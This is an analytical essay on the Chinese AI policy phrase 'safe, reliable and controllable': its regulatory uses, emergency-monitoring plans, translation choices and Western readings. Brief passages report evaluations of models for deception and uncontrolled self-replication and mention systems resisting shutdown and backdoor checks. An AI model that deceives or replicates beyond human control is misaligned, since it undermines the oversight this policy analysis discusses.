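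*Kekao* ("reliable") does appear, but with a modest meaning. Article 4 of the measures requires companies to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. In the standard, improving reliability means formatting answers sensibly and making their content more useful. An answer is unreliable if it contains no gross errors but doesn't help the user. By that definition, the two evasive replies about Uyghur culture were *anquan* but not very *kekao*.

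Officials have since had opportunities to connect the formula with political content. In November 2025 Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the CAC, spoke at the same forum in Wuzhen as the vice-minister of justice who used the formula. In China Daily's (2025) account, Yang named data security gaps, algorithmic bias and deepfakes as the new technical risks and did not mention political content. He also called for tougher enforcement against illegal uses of AI, which could include generating the content that Article 4 bans.

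Regulators therefore rarely, if ever, say clearly that generated content must be *kekong*. The argument that the formula covers control over content rests mostly on their actions.

### One programme or two?

A sceptic could argue that content rules and human control are separate programmes that happen to share the word *anquan*. The scope of the 2023 measures supports this. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures would not cover a laboratory that built a system that resists shutdown and kept it private. The exemption makes sense in rules about what the public reads, but it would be a strange gap in rules meant to keep AI under human control.

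The list of 31 risks also fits the sceptic's argument. It omits systems that copy themselves or seek power, although TC260, the committee that administers the standard, had included both dangers in its safety framework the year before. The committee evidently thought they belonged in a different document.

But many of the same people and companies work both on controlling what AI systems say and on keeping AI under human control. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard, according to China Media Project. The standard's list of main drafters includes a Wang Yingchun, very probably the Shanghai researcher who later praised the second version of the framework for aiming to keep AI under human control. This overlap is weak evidence that they treat the two as one problem, because the same people can work on separate problems.

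The standard's contents are better evidence against a clean separation. Companies have to check their models for hidden back doors, block attacks by malicious users, prepare for emergencies and filter out subversive content, all in the name of *anquan*. The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called for a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. Engineers following that document would have dealt with foreign suppliers, hackers and forbidden opinions together.

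Like containment of risk, control over content depends on a basic form of human control, because a company can correct or withdraw a chatbot on official orders only if the system obeys its operators. But passing the content tests is little evidence of how a system would behave if it could act as well as talk.

The sceptic is right about the wording and the purpose of the rules, but goes too far in treating the use of *anquan* as a coincidence. A public chatbot in China must give acceptable political answers to count as *anquan*, which is the first word of the formula. The formula therefore covers control over content even if *kekong* does not refer to it. Content control probably wasn't part of the formula's meaning at first, because the State Council adopted the formula six years before China had rules for generative AI, when the censors had little say over the technology.

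## Keeping the risks of AI development within limits

The State Council's 2017 plan already asked regulators to keep the development of AI within an *anquan kekong* (safe and controllable) range. In this sense, regulators control the course of the technology as it spreads through the country. City officials control traffic in a similar way, by setting speed limits, watching the roads and sending ambulances rather than driving the cars themselves.

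"Controllable" in the sense of keeping risks within limits covers some harms that the word's other meanings miss. AI can put half the clerks in a hospital out of work even if it follows its operators' instructions, runs on Chinese chips and produces no political content. The 2017 plan covers such effects, but the State Council didn't set a number of lost jobs or accidents that would put AI outside the range.

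### Monitoring

At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026 he recommended the same three to all countries. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou pointed out in DigiChina's forum that the wording was new in 2025, but a recent revision of the national emergency plan already contained similar mechanisms.

The party's Central Committee and the State Council had published that plan, *国家突发事件总体应急预案* (2025), two months before the session. It mainly covers floods, earthquakes, industrial accidents, epidemics and terrorist attacks, and it mentions AI once, in a list. Xi was probably asking officials to extend to AI a method they already used for floods.

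Monitoring is supposed to be continuous, so it has no trigger. The plan requires ministries and local governments to watch for early signs of incidents in many areas, including weather, animal diseases, unusual financial movements and AI *anquan*, and to propose warnings. A river's level is an early sign of a flood, but the plan gives no equivalent sign for AI. If an AI dosing system starts to make mistakes, each hospital may see only one or two odd cases and blame staff error, and the pattern appears only when someone compares figures from many hospitals.

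In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and provide early warnings. His call came 17 months after Xi's request for one, which suggests that national monitoring was still far from complete. Chen also wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June and that AI was outpacing laws and ethical standards, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

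Chen's broad list of risks includes political rumours that hostile forces spread with generative AI, cyberattacks, Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign AI products, and foreign restrictions on access to advanced technology. A platform that monitored all of these would serve control over content and supply as well as containment. Xi's three systems are methods that officials can use against whatever they count as a risk.

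### Early warning

Under the emergency plan, officials issue a warning when a natural disaster, an accident or a public health incident is about to happen or has become more likely. Warnings have four levels, marked blue, yellow, orange and red, and the State Council or the ministries it chooses set the thresholds. Governments at county level or above issue the warnings or authorise other bodies to do so. Governments can then evacuate people, close public places and suspend work or production. They may bang gongs and knock on doors to reach people who might not get text messages.

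This works well for dangers tied to a particular place, but a faulty update to a dosing system could reach hospitals in Chengdu and Harbin in the same minute, and a county official in either place would know little about the cause. Every hospital that uses the system would need the warning, and the supplier is most likely to have a list of them. A warning system for AI therefore depends much more than a flood warning does on companies telling regulators what has gone wrong.

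Officials also apply the idea of early warning to slower harms. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised stronger monitoring and early warning of the risk that AI will replace workers. Wang paired this with changes to social security, according to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026). Emergency response cannot address a ten-year fall in demand for clerks, so "controllable" here must include ordinary social policy.

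### Emergency response

Emergency response begins when an incident has happened or officials judge that it is about to. The organisation involved must act first, bringing the situation under control and reporting it truthfully to the local authorities. Provincial leaders normally take charge of the most serious incidents, and the national leadership can set up its own command.

The ministry involved depends on the type of incident, and the plan has no category for AI. If a system gave thousands of patients the wrong dose, the National Health Commission would probably lead, because it handles health emergencies. If AI agents broke into the hospitals' networks, the response would be led by the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, the party name of the internet regulator, which coordinates the response to cyber, data and information security incidents. The same office would most likely handle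 a model that copied itself out of a laboratory, though the plan may not have been written with such a case in mind.

One instruction in the plan suits that case fairly well: officials should decisively raise the level of response to extreme events that are improbable, dangerous and out of the ordinary. But the measures that follow are mostly physical, such as searching for survivors, sealing off areas and requisitioning supplies. The plan leaves the details to specialised plans for each kind of incident. Some of the powers that would matter most in an AI emergency, such as suspending a service, are in the rules for public chatbots instead.

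Wang also wanted countries to notify each other of vulnerabilities and to coordinate their warnings and responses in emergencies that cross borders. Sina Finance (2026) reported him as saying that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international one.

China's technical groundwork for limiting AI risks is uneven. By August 2026, the country had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). The market regulator announced in November that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) presents such standards as a way to spread AI through the economy. China has also worked with other countries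 on a guideline for risks such as deepfakes and model "poisoning", but the guideline is still a proposal.

The number of standards is therefore a poor measure of how well risks are contained. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the government think tank CAICT found that defences were still exploratory, that testing was becoming harder, and that traditional management methods fitted AI badly.

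### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

Legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law when they amended it in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Some members of the legislature's standing committee, along with local governments and members of the public, had asked for the law to address the spread of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

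The new Article 20, which Jin (2026) quotes in *促进人工智能健康发展*, commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms and to building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. Finally, it returns to promoting AI's use and "healthy development". A second provision supports using AI to improve cybersecurity.

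All the commitments in Article 20 are the state's. The article places no duties on companies, so they can't violate it. The amended law has larger fines, up to 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*. But these fines are for cybersecurity failures, and the amendments did not change network operators' duties, as Ruan notes in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

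A company that supplies hospitals with a dosing system could thus face a heavy fine if poor security let thieves take patient records. If the network were secure but the system got the doses wrong, regulators could not penalize the company under Article 20 and would have to use other laws, such as those on medical products.

### The announcement of November 2026

China still had no national law specifically on AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In March, the justice minister, He Rong, had said that China would speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields that year. Wang went slightly further on 3 November, saying that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation itself. He was describing work for the five-year plan period, which runs to 2030, so "speed up" does not imply a specific date.

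Two days later, China Daily reported that a senior prosecutor, Liu Taizong, had promised to work with legislators on legal frameworks "such as the AI law". Liu also used a close variant of the formula, saying that whether AI became a "trustworthy, reliable and controllable tool" or a source of risks depended on the rule of law (*Legal system must keep pace with AI growth*, 2026). This is about as clear a statement of the containment sense as any official has made.

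Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. For the hospital's system, they would cover the collection of patient data, training, testing, daily use and retirement. Unlike the 2023 rules for public chatbots, such standards could apply to a dangerous model while it was still in a laboratory, if regulators made them binding.

The announcement also says that officials would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer fit. New rules would come with transition periods, and companies would get advice on how to comply. The NDRC would support "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under supervision before they have to meet all the usual rules. Each sandbox would have procedures for entry, testing, use and exit, and a plan for dealing with any harm. The sandboxes are a fairly literal version of the 2017 plan's controllable range,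 since a hospital could test a new system on one ward and end the trial before other wards used it.

Wang said the government would also push companies that develop or operate AI to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. An early warning system depends most on this information, but Wang described providing it as something the government would encourage, with no penalty attached.

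The duties in these texts fall mostly on officials:

| Text | Status | Who has to act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan | Published February 2025 | Officials must monitor, warn and respond; organisations must control and report incidents | Officials and others who break the rules answer under state law or party discipline |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026 | The state must support AI and strengthen supervision | None in the article |
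| Cybersecurity Law, cybersecurity duties | In force; higher fines since January 2026 | Network operators and other companies | Up to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for an individual |
| NDRC announcement | Promise of November 2026 | Officials must prepare laws and standards; companies would disclose risks and report incidents | None yet |

Specialists disagreed in 2025 about how soon Xi's request would lead to action. In DigiChina's forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, read it as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". Wagner and Zhou doubted that it would speed up the work much, because standards bodies already had detailed work plans. By late 2026 both views had proved partly right. China had a second safety framework, an article on AI in a national law and guidelines on AI agents, but officials were still calling for the general law and the supervision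 platform.

### The horse that runs fast and steadily

In Shanghai, Xi said that China was making AI *anquan, kekao, kekong* and letting this 千里马 (*qianlima*) run both fast and steadily. A *qianlima* is a horse that can cover a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day. Xi's *Full text* (2026), the official English version of the speech, calls the horse a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability".

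The image of a horse lets leaders ask for rapid adoption and control at the same time. A good horse runs steadily, and one that stumbles loses the race. On this view, money spent on testing also helps AI spread, because a scandal over wrong doses would make hospitals afraid of it. Zhao Peng, a law professor whom Jin interviewed, interpreted Article 20 similarly. He said the state should encourage innovation and also help it enter society smoothly, to protect the people whose rights it affects.

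State media developed the image within a day. A Xinhua commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), equated running fast with the momentum of development and running steadily with the "bottom line" of safety. A Xinhua essay the next day, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), warned that a *qianlima* without reins might become a wild horse that humans can no longer control. The essay therefore moves from containing risks to human control of AI, because reins suggest direct control of one system rather than a regulator's oversight of the whole field.

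The pairing also appears in government plans. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for its "AI Plus" programme in *关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*. Smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *Anquan kekong* is the last of five general requirements in the same passage, after planning ahead, systematic organisation, separate policies for each industry, and openness. Caijing (2026) reported that Wang, at the press conference where he promised new laws, also promised to lower the barriers to adoption and to keep building centres that test AI applications in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine.

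### When speed and steadiness conflict

The horse metaphor is least helpful when slowing down is the only way to be safe. If a hospital needs another year to test its dosing system but the local government has an adoption target for next year, somebody has to choose between finishing the tests and meeting the target.

There is a good case that development usually takes priority over control. The adoption targets have figures and dates, while the requirement to be *anquan kekong* has neither. Officials will have to explain a missed target, but they may never be questioned about neglecting the requirement unless something goes badly wrong. China's leaders have also loosened rules under economic pressure. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, just as ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership responded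 by giving up some control to help the companies catch up.

But the same leaders had recently done the opposite. Between 2020 and 2022 the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry. They were willing to destroy businesses worth tens of billions of dollars. Singer and Sheehan explain both periods with one pattern, in which the party favours growth when it feels technologically weak and control when it feels strong. A healthy economy also makes control easier to impose. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China has had more confidence in its technology but a weak economy, so the pattern no longer gives a clear prediction.

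The crackdown is better evidence that leaders will accept economic harm to keep political control than that they will accept it to contain the risks of AI. Most of its targets were powerful companies, and the AI rules of those years dealt mainly with what people saw online. The 2023 rules also suggest that political control takes priority. A chatbot that gives a patient poor medical advice and one that criticises the party are both failures of *anquan*, but when regulators softened their draft under economic pressure, they relaxed the requirement for accuracy and kept the ban on subversion.

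## English translations and Western readings of the phrase

Xi used the same three Chinese words in October 2018, April 2025 and July 2026. The official English translation was "safe, reliable and controllable" the first two times and "safe, secure and controllable" the third. Someone who read only the English could reasonably think that China had changed its policy.

### The versions compared

The oldest translation is DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), which appeared twelve days after the State Council released the plan. DigiChina also translated the 2018 readout in full, as *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). Two much shorter news reports were also available in English. Xinhua's ran on dbw.cn as *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018), and Cao (2018) wrote *Advance AI to spur economy,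 Xi urges* for China Daily.

CSET and CSIS have each translated the 2025 readout in full. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered it in two English reports, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 27 April, and *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 29 April. The Shanghai speech has an official English text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), and an official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

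| Chinese text | English version | Wording of the formula | Differences from the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, July 2017 | DigiChina | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | *Anquan* is "safe" here but "secure" elsewhere in the plan |
| Readout, October 2018 | DigiChina | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | Full translation |
| Readout, October 2018 | Xinhua, in dbw.cn | "safe, reliable and controllable" | Omits public security, AI in government and global competition |
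| Readout, October 2018 | Cao | None | Omits the formula and all mention of risk |
| Readout, April 2025 | CSET | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Lacks the sentence on China's weaknesses |
| Readout, April 2025 | CSIS | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Full translation |
| Readout, April 2025 | Xinhua, 27 April | "safe, reliable and controllable" | Omits the subject of the session; separates the formula from laws and ethics |
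| Readout, April 2025 | Xinhua, 29 April | "safety, reliability and controllability" | Close to the full text |
| Speech, July 2026 | Official English of Xi | "safe, secure and controllable" | Drops "reliable" |
| Speech, July 2026 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "safe, secure and controllable" | Drops "reliable"; omits "trusted tool" and "loss of control" |

### Safe or secure

*Anquan* covers protection from both accidents ("safe") and threats ("secure"), and English translators usually have to choose one. In 2018 DigiChina's translators chose "secure" for a paragraph that already contained "public security" and "national security". This keeps the three uses of *anquan* consistent, as they are in Chinese, but largely loses the sense of accidents. In translating the 2017 plan, DigiChina had used both words, writing that AI's development should be "safe" and its applications "secure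 and controllable". An English reader comparing the two passages would assume that the State Council had asked for two different things. There was some logic to "secure and controllable", since it was by then the usual English for the term in China's rules on bank equipment.

Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, discussed the translation in a 2025 note to *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina's forum of specialists on that year's readout. He wrote that "safe" could also be "secure", the word DigiChina had used in 2018, and said that translating the term is "challenging, rarely perfect, and varies by context".

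Some specialists use both words. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous, as does the newsletter AI Safety in China. The slash preserves the ambiguity but is too clumsy for a president's speech.

The official translators of 2026 similarly gave *anquan* two English words, joined by "and", and dropped *kekao* ("reliable"), perhaps to keep a group of three. The omission doesn't look like a slip, because the Ministry of Foreign Affairs summary also leaves out reliability when it reports that foreign leaders praised China's commitment to "safety and security, and controllability". The translation loses the only one of the three words that was mainly about whether a system does its job well.

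Elsewhere in the speech, the official translation uses "security" alone, which sometimes fits badly. Xi asked how people can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, which the official English renders as "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an independent translation that the AI model Claude produced and Sinocism edited, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" "Safety" is better because the question is presumably about bad decisions, not intruders. A foreign reader looking for signs that Xi worries about AI accidents could easily miss this one in the official text.

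The largest change in the official English concerns development. In the Chinese text of the speech, Xi says that China has always insisted on 发展和安全并重, giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. The official translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which treats development as the activity in which China is being careful rather than as a goal of equal weight. A Chinese official would understand that safety must not come at the expense of growth, while an English reader might well conclude that safety comes first. Whether or not the translators intended it, the English makes China look more cautious to foreign readers than Xi's own words do.

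### What the official English leaves out

Leaving material out of an English version can mislead readers more than a questionable choice of adjective. When DigiChina published its 2018 translation, it explained that official media had given much less detail in English than in Chinese, as often happens.

Xinhua's English report omits the passage on AI in government and public security, and goes straight from "housekeeping" to risk. The phrase therefore comes just after a list of household services, which makes it look rather like consumer protection. The report also puts the phrase in its own sentence, separate from the one on national security.

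Xinhua's English also uses "safe" for AI and "secure" for the state and its technology, a distinction that Xi's Chinese doesn't make. AI should be "safe", but officials should "secure" national security, and core technologies should be "securely kept in our own hands". DigiChina translates that last expression as "firmly grasped", and the Chinese there doesn't use *anquan*.

Cao's report for China Daily leaves out the risks and presents the session as being about economic growth. The South China Morning Post used the word "control" in its headline, but was referring to China's firm grasp of core technologies. Readers could therefore see the same meeting as a promise of safe AI, a growth plan or a bid for dominance, depending on which English report they read.

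In 2025 Xinhua translated much more. Both of its reports keep Xi's paragraph on risk, and their differences from the Chinese are subtler. The 27 April version doesn't mention that the session was about strengthening the regulation of AI as well as its development. It also splits one long Chinese sentence in two, with laws and ethical guidelines in the first part and the phrase attached only to the monitoring, warning and emergency systems in the second. In Chinese, all of these measures serve to make AI *anquan*, *kekao* and *kekong*. Someone who relied on this version could think "controllable" refers to technical surveillance and overlook the law. The 29 April version joins the measures together again.

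The foreign ministry's summary of the 2026 speech keeps the clause on human control but omits Xi's remark that AI should be a trusted tool and his warning about *shikong*, "loss of control". The full official English version includes both. Anyone who reads only the summary would miss the expression that the specialist Rebecca Arcesati thought was the most interesting thing Xi said about control.

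### "Autonomously controllable"

*Zizhu kekong*, the expression for technology free of problematic foreign dependence, has given translators more trouble than the formula. In the 2025 readout, Xi applied it to AI hardware and software. CSET translated it as "autonomously controllable" and CSIS as "autonomous, controllable". Xinhua used "independent, controllable" on 27 April and "autonomous, controllable" two days later. *Directing AI*, published on the China Media Project's site Lingua Sinica, translates it as "self-controlled".

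In English writing on AI, "autonomous" usually describes a machine that acts without people. An "autonomously controllable" system therefore sounds like one that controls itself, which is nearly the opposite of human control. A reader who fears runaway AI could be alarmed by a sentence about chips. "Autonomous, controllable" is a little better, but it still suggests a machine that acts on its own, even if people can stop it. "Self-controlled" normally describes a person with restraint, though Lingua Sinica explains at once that Xi was calling for independence from foreign suppliers.

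"Independent and controllable" is the least misleading short version, although it doesn't specify independence from whom. DigiChina translates *zizhu* as "independent" or "indigenous", and Webster's note gives the clear meaning as "independent of problematic foreign dependencies or interference". Webster's wording is the only version here that an English reader can't mistake for a description of robots, but it is too long for most sentences.

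*Zizhu* is as ambiguous in Chinese as "autonomous" is in English, but Chinese readers seldom have to think about it because they know *zizhu kekong* as a fixed expression. English readers of the translation don't have that familiarity.

The word can also mislead outside the fixed expression. In 2024 AI Safety in China reported that Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the internet regulator, wanted to "strengthen development of autonomous large models and computing capabilities". He almost certainly meant models that China develops for itself, but subscribers to a newsletter about AI safety had good reason to think he meant models that act on their own.

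### Who depends on the English?

People who can't read Chinese rely on these translations and often change the wording further. The clearest example is in the trade press, where the French publication ActuIA quotes Xi at length and credits Xinhua. The quotation follows Xinhua's English almost clause by clause, but "self-reliance" has become "autonomy" and "safe" has become "secure", probably because the passage was translated into French and back. ActuIA also has Xi insisting on "complete autonomy" of hardware and software, although "complete" appears in none of the full translations.

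The Decoder's *Xi Jinping rallies China to close the AI gap* reduces the formula to "safety and control". This replaces "controllable", a property of AI, with something a government exercises. CDO Magazine's *Xi Jinping Calls for Self-Reliance to Drive China’s AI Ambitions* (2025) drops the idea of control and uses "safe and responsible development". "Responsible" suggests companies that behave well of their own accord.

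It is harder to tell whether news agencies and larger papers worked from the Chinese or the official English. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s Xi Calls for Self-Sufficiency in AI Development amid US Rivalry* quotes Xi on a "new whole national system", a phrase that doesn't appear in Xinhua's English, so someone probably translated it from the Chinese. The Associated Press seems to have used both languages in July 2026. The headline of *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) includes "symphony of global cooperation", which is closer to Xi's Chinese than the official "international cooperation". But *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes him on the "overstretching" of national security concerns, which is the official translators' word.

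Policy research is one step further removed from the source. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, cites the South China Morning Post, the Carnegie Endowment and a Chinese association's website for some of its evidence on Chinese views. These citations show that the paper relies on intermediaries, but they don't show that it misreads the phrase.

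Xi called AI a potential 国际公共产品, which CSET and CSIS translate as "international public good" and Xinhua's English reports as "global public good". In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment quoted the "global" version and based part of his argument on it. He argued that Xi had borrowed the phrase from statements such as one that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024, and he took this as a sign that ideas from international AI safety had reached the leadership.

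The exact match depends on Xinhua's translation. Even a perfect match would have been weaker evidence than Singer suggested, because Xi was describing AI itself as the public good and then turned to help for developing countries. In Sheehan's account, a report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory had used the expression for safety research that governments should pay for and share. But Singer's other arguments rested on Xi's description of the risks as unprecedented and his list of monitoring and response systems, both of which are in the Chinese text.

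### Growing agreement on catastrophic risk

Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, made the best-known case that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were moving closer together, but he did not use the phrase as evidence. In his 2024 article he wrote that Chinese leaders had used it for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems. This reading fits the 2018 readout better than it fits the longer extracts from the same speech.

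Sheehan drew his evidence from other sources. Senior computer scientists, including Gao Wen and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had begun to warn of catastrophe. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a British summit in 2023, although Sheehan thought it might have done so mainly to keep its place in international discussions. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a policy document, the Third Plenum decision.

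Sheehan noted that that clause comes in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the control of biological risks, while AI-generated content is in a separate section. He concluded from this that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but admitted that the official commentary was mixed. An explainer listed employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which are three of the four problems in the 2017 plan. An article in the *People's Daily* instead called for research on the "safety and controllability" of general-purpose models.

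In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) similarly described AI risk as an issue on which British and Chinese national security interests had aligned. He later found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States, after Chinese companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024.

The third member of this group is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The line comes from the title of issue 422 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025), and is much bolder than the text. Clark was discussing one study, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. He found almost complete overlap with the risks that American companies test for, but concluded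 only that there was "some agreement" among researchers about what to study.

The study is good evidence that some Chinese scientists take human control seriously, especially because it found the greatest risk of uncontrolled self-replication in Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It doesn't show what Xi means by the phrase. Clark also noticed that the laboratory hadn't tested whether models follow party doctrine, a test that many Chinese companies run.

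### Political control first

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, criticised all three in the summer of 2025 because he thought the hope of a shared understanding deserved more caution. His main evidence was the 2025 content standard. Its contributors included many of the companies behind the December pledge, as well as two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He inferred that the signatories probably understood *anquan* much as it is used in the standard, to mean a party-led project that puts political security first.

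He also made a moral argument. Some Western specialists say the catastrophic risks of AI include the possibility that authoritarian governments could use it to manipulate information and shape public opinion. On that view, the same behavior that lets a chatbot pass the Chinese test makes it unsafe.

Colville's inference about the pledge is somewhat persuasive. A company that must satisfy the internet regulator before launching a chatbot will think of that test when it sees the word *anquan*. But the standard covers services for the public, so it is little evidence of whether the companies' engineers, or the Politburo, also worry about a system escaping control. The companies could have both concerns in mind, especially since *anquan* covers both.

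### Continuity and amplification

The contributors to DigiChina's 2025 forum had the narrower task of interpreting one readout. Helen Toner of CSET saw continuity, and much of her evidence was what Xi left out. The readout doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, agents or human-level AI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner allowed that the leaders might prefer not to emphasise newer issues before an outside audience. The readout's vagueness is therefore poor evidence that the leaders hadn't discussed those issues.

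Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's existing position. They gave more weight than Toner did to the full paragraph on risk. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the most extreme dangers had been on the agenda, because Chinese standards bodies and security experts increasingly mention threats to human existence.

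### Does translation explain the disagreement?

English wording does not seem to drive these interpretations, since people who write "secure" don't tend to see national security in the phrase and those who write "safe" don't tend to see runaway machines. Sheehan writes "safe/secure" and sees national security in the formula but growing concern about catastrophe in other texts. Wagner and Zhou write "safe" and remain cautious. Colville usually writes "AI safety" and is the most sceptical of all.

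Several of them plainly work from the Chinese. Sheehan offers his own, more literal translation of the Third Plenum clause beside the official one. He and Colville discussed the Chinese word *anquan* in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024). Sheehan said that in AI policy it used to mean mostly ideological and content security, and that officials had begun to use it in a sense closer to the Western one. The two men therefore agreed on what the word could mean a year before they appeared on opposite sides. Clark, by contrast, quoted a study that was already in English.

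Sheehan and Colville disagree mainly because they look at different evidence for different purposes. Sheehan wanted to know where Chinese thinking was heading, so he studied scientists' warnings and new clauses in party documents. Colville asked what a company must do before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and the binding rules matter most for that question. Both can be right, because a government can spend most of its effort on censorship while its worry about losing control of AI grows from a low level.

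English usage does support Colville on one point, since neither "safe" nor "secure" would make most Western readers think of censorship. The companies' English version of the December pledge has "AI safety and security", which covers accidents and hackers but doesn't suggest censorship either. Choosing between the two adjectives wouldn't convey that meaning, so a translator would have to explain it in a note.

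In *Decoding China Dictionary*, Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues (2025) raise a broader version of Colville's concern, arguing that the party has adopted words such as "democracy" and "human rights" and given them meanings that don't threaten its power. The similarity is unsurprising, since Bandurski also directs the China Media Project. But *anquan* has a different history, because it was a broad Chinese word into which foreigners read their own debate, rather than a foreign term that Chinese officials redefined. The dictionary's introduction lists AI safety, along with consumer rights and environmental protection, among the Chinese policies that are not repressive, and it identifies many concerns that China shares with Western states.

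### Later statements

By October 2025 the two sides disagreed less. Sheehan and Singer wrote that the party's focus on political content was "unwavering" and would probably remain its top priority. They judged that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. But they also thought that the second safety framework might be giving substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic. They didn't mention Colville, but they agreed with much of his point about priorities while keeping Sheehan's about the trend.

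Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wrote that China's early rules were meant to protect its existing control of information, but that regulators had since used the same tools to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin to set limits on agents. If so, content control came first partly for historical reasons, and the tools built for it can serve other purposes.

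The Shanghai speech that month revived the discussion. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, noted that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. What she found new was *shikong*, "loss of control", which she had not known Xi to use about AI specifically. She took it to mean systems that go wrong, but wasn't sure that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' fear of misaligned AI. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's theory journal had suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

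Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks, but Xi had now given the risks of AI a prominent place. She linked the shift to the progress of Chinese models, which makes the dangers less remote and gives Beijing more reason to reassure foreign customers. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected it to lead soon to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

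Arcesati and Lu both picked out the expression 内生和衍生风险, which the official translators rendered as "inherent and secondary risks". English readers could take "secondary" to mean minor, but 衍生 means "derived", and a derived risk can be larger than the inherent one. Both analysts printed the Chinese characters next to the official English, so readers of Chinese can check the translation. Neither treated the derived risks as unimportant.

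Sheehan has proposed a test that depends less on vocabulary. The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously", Sheehan expects the Americans to ask how China detects the risk and what safeguards it has built, rather than take the officials at their word. The level of detail in the answers would show whether anyone had thought hard about the problem. Chinese officials could ask the Americans the same questions.
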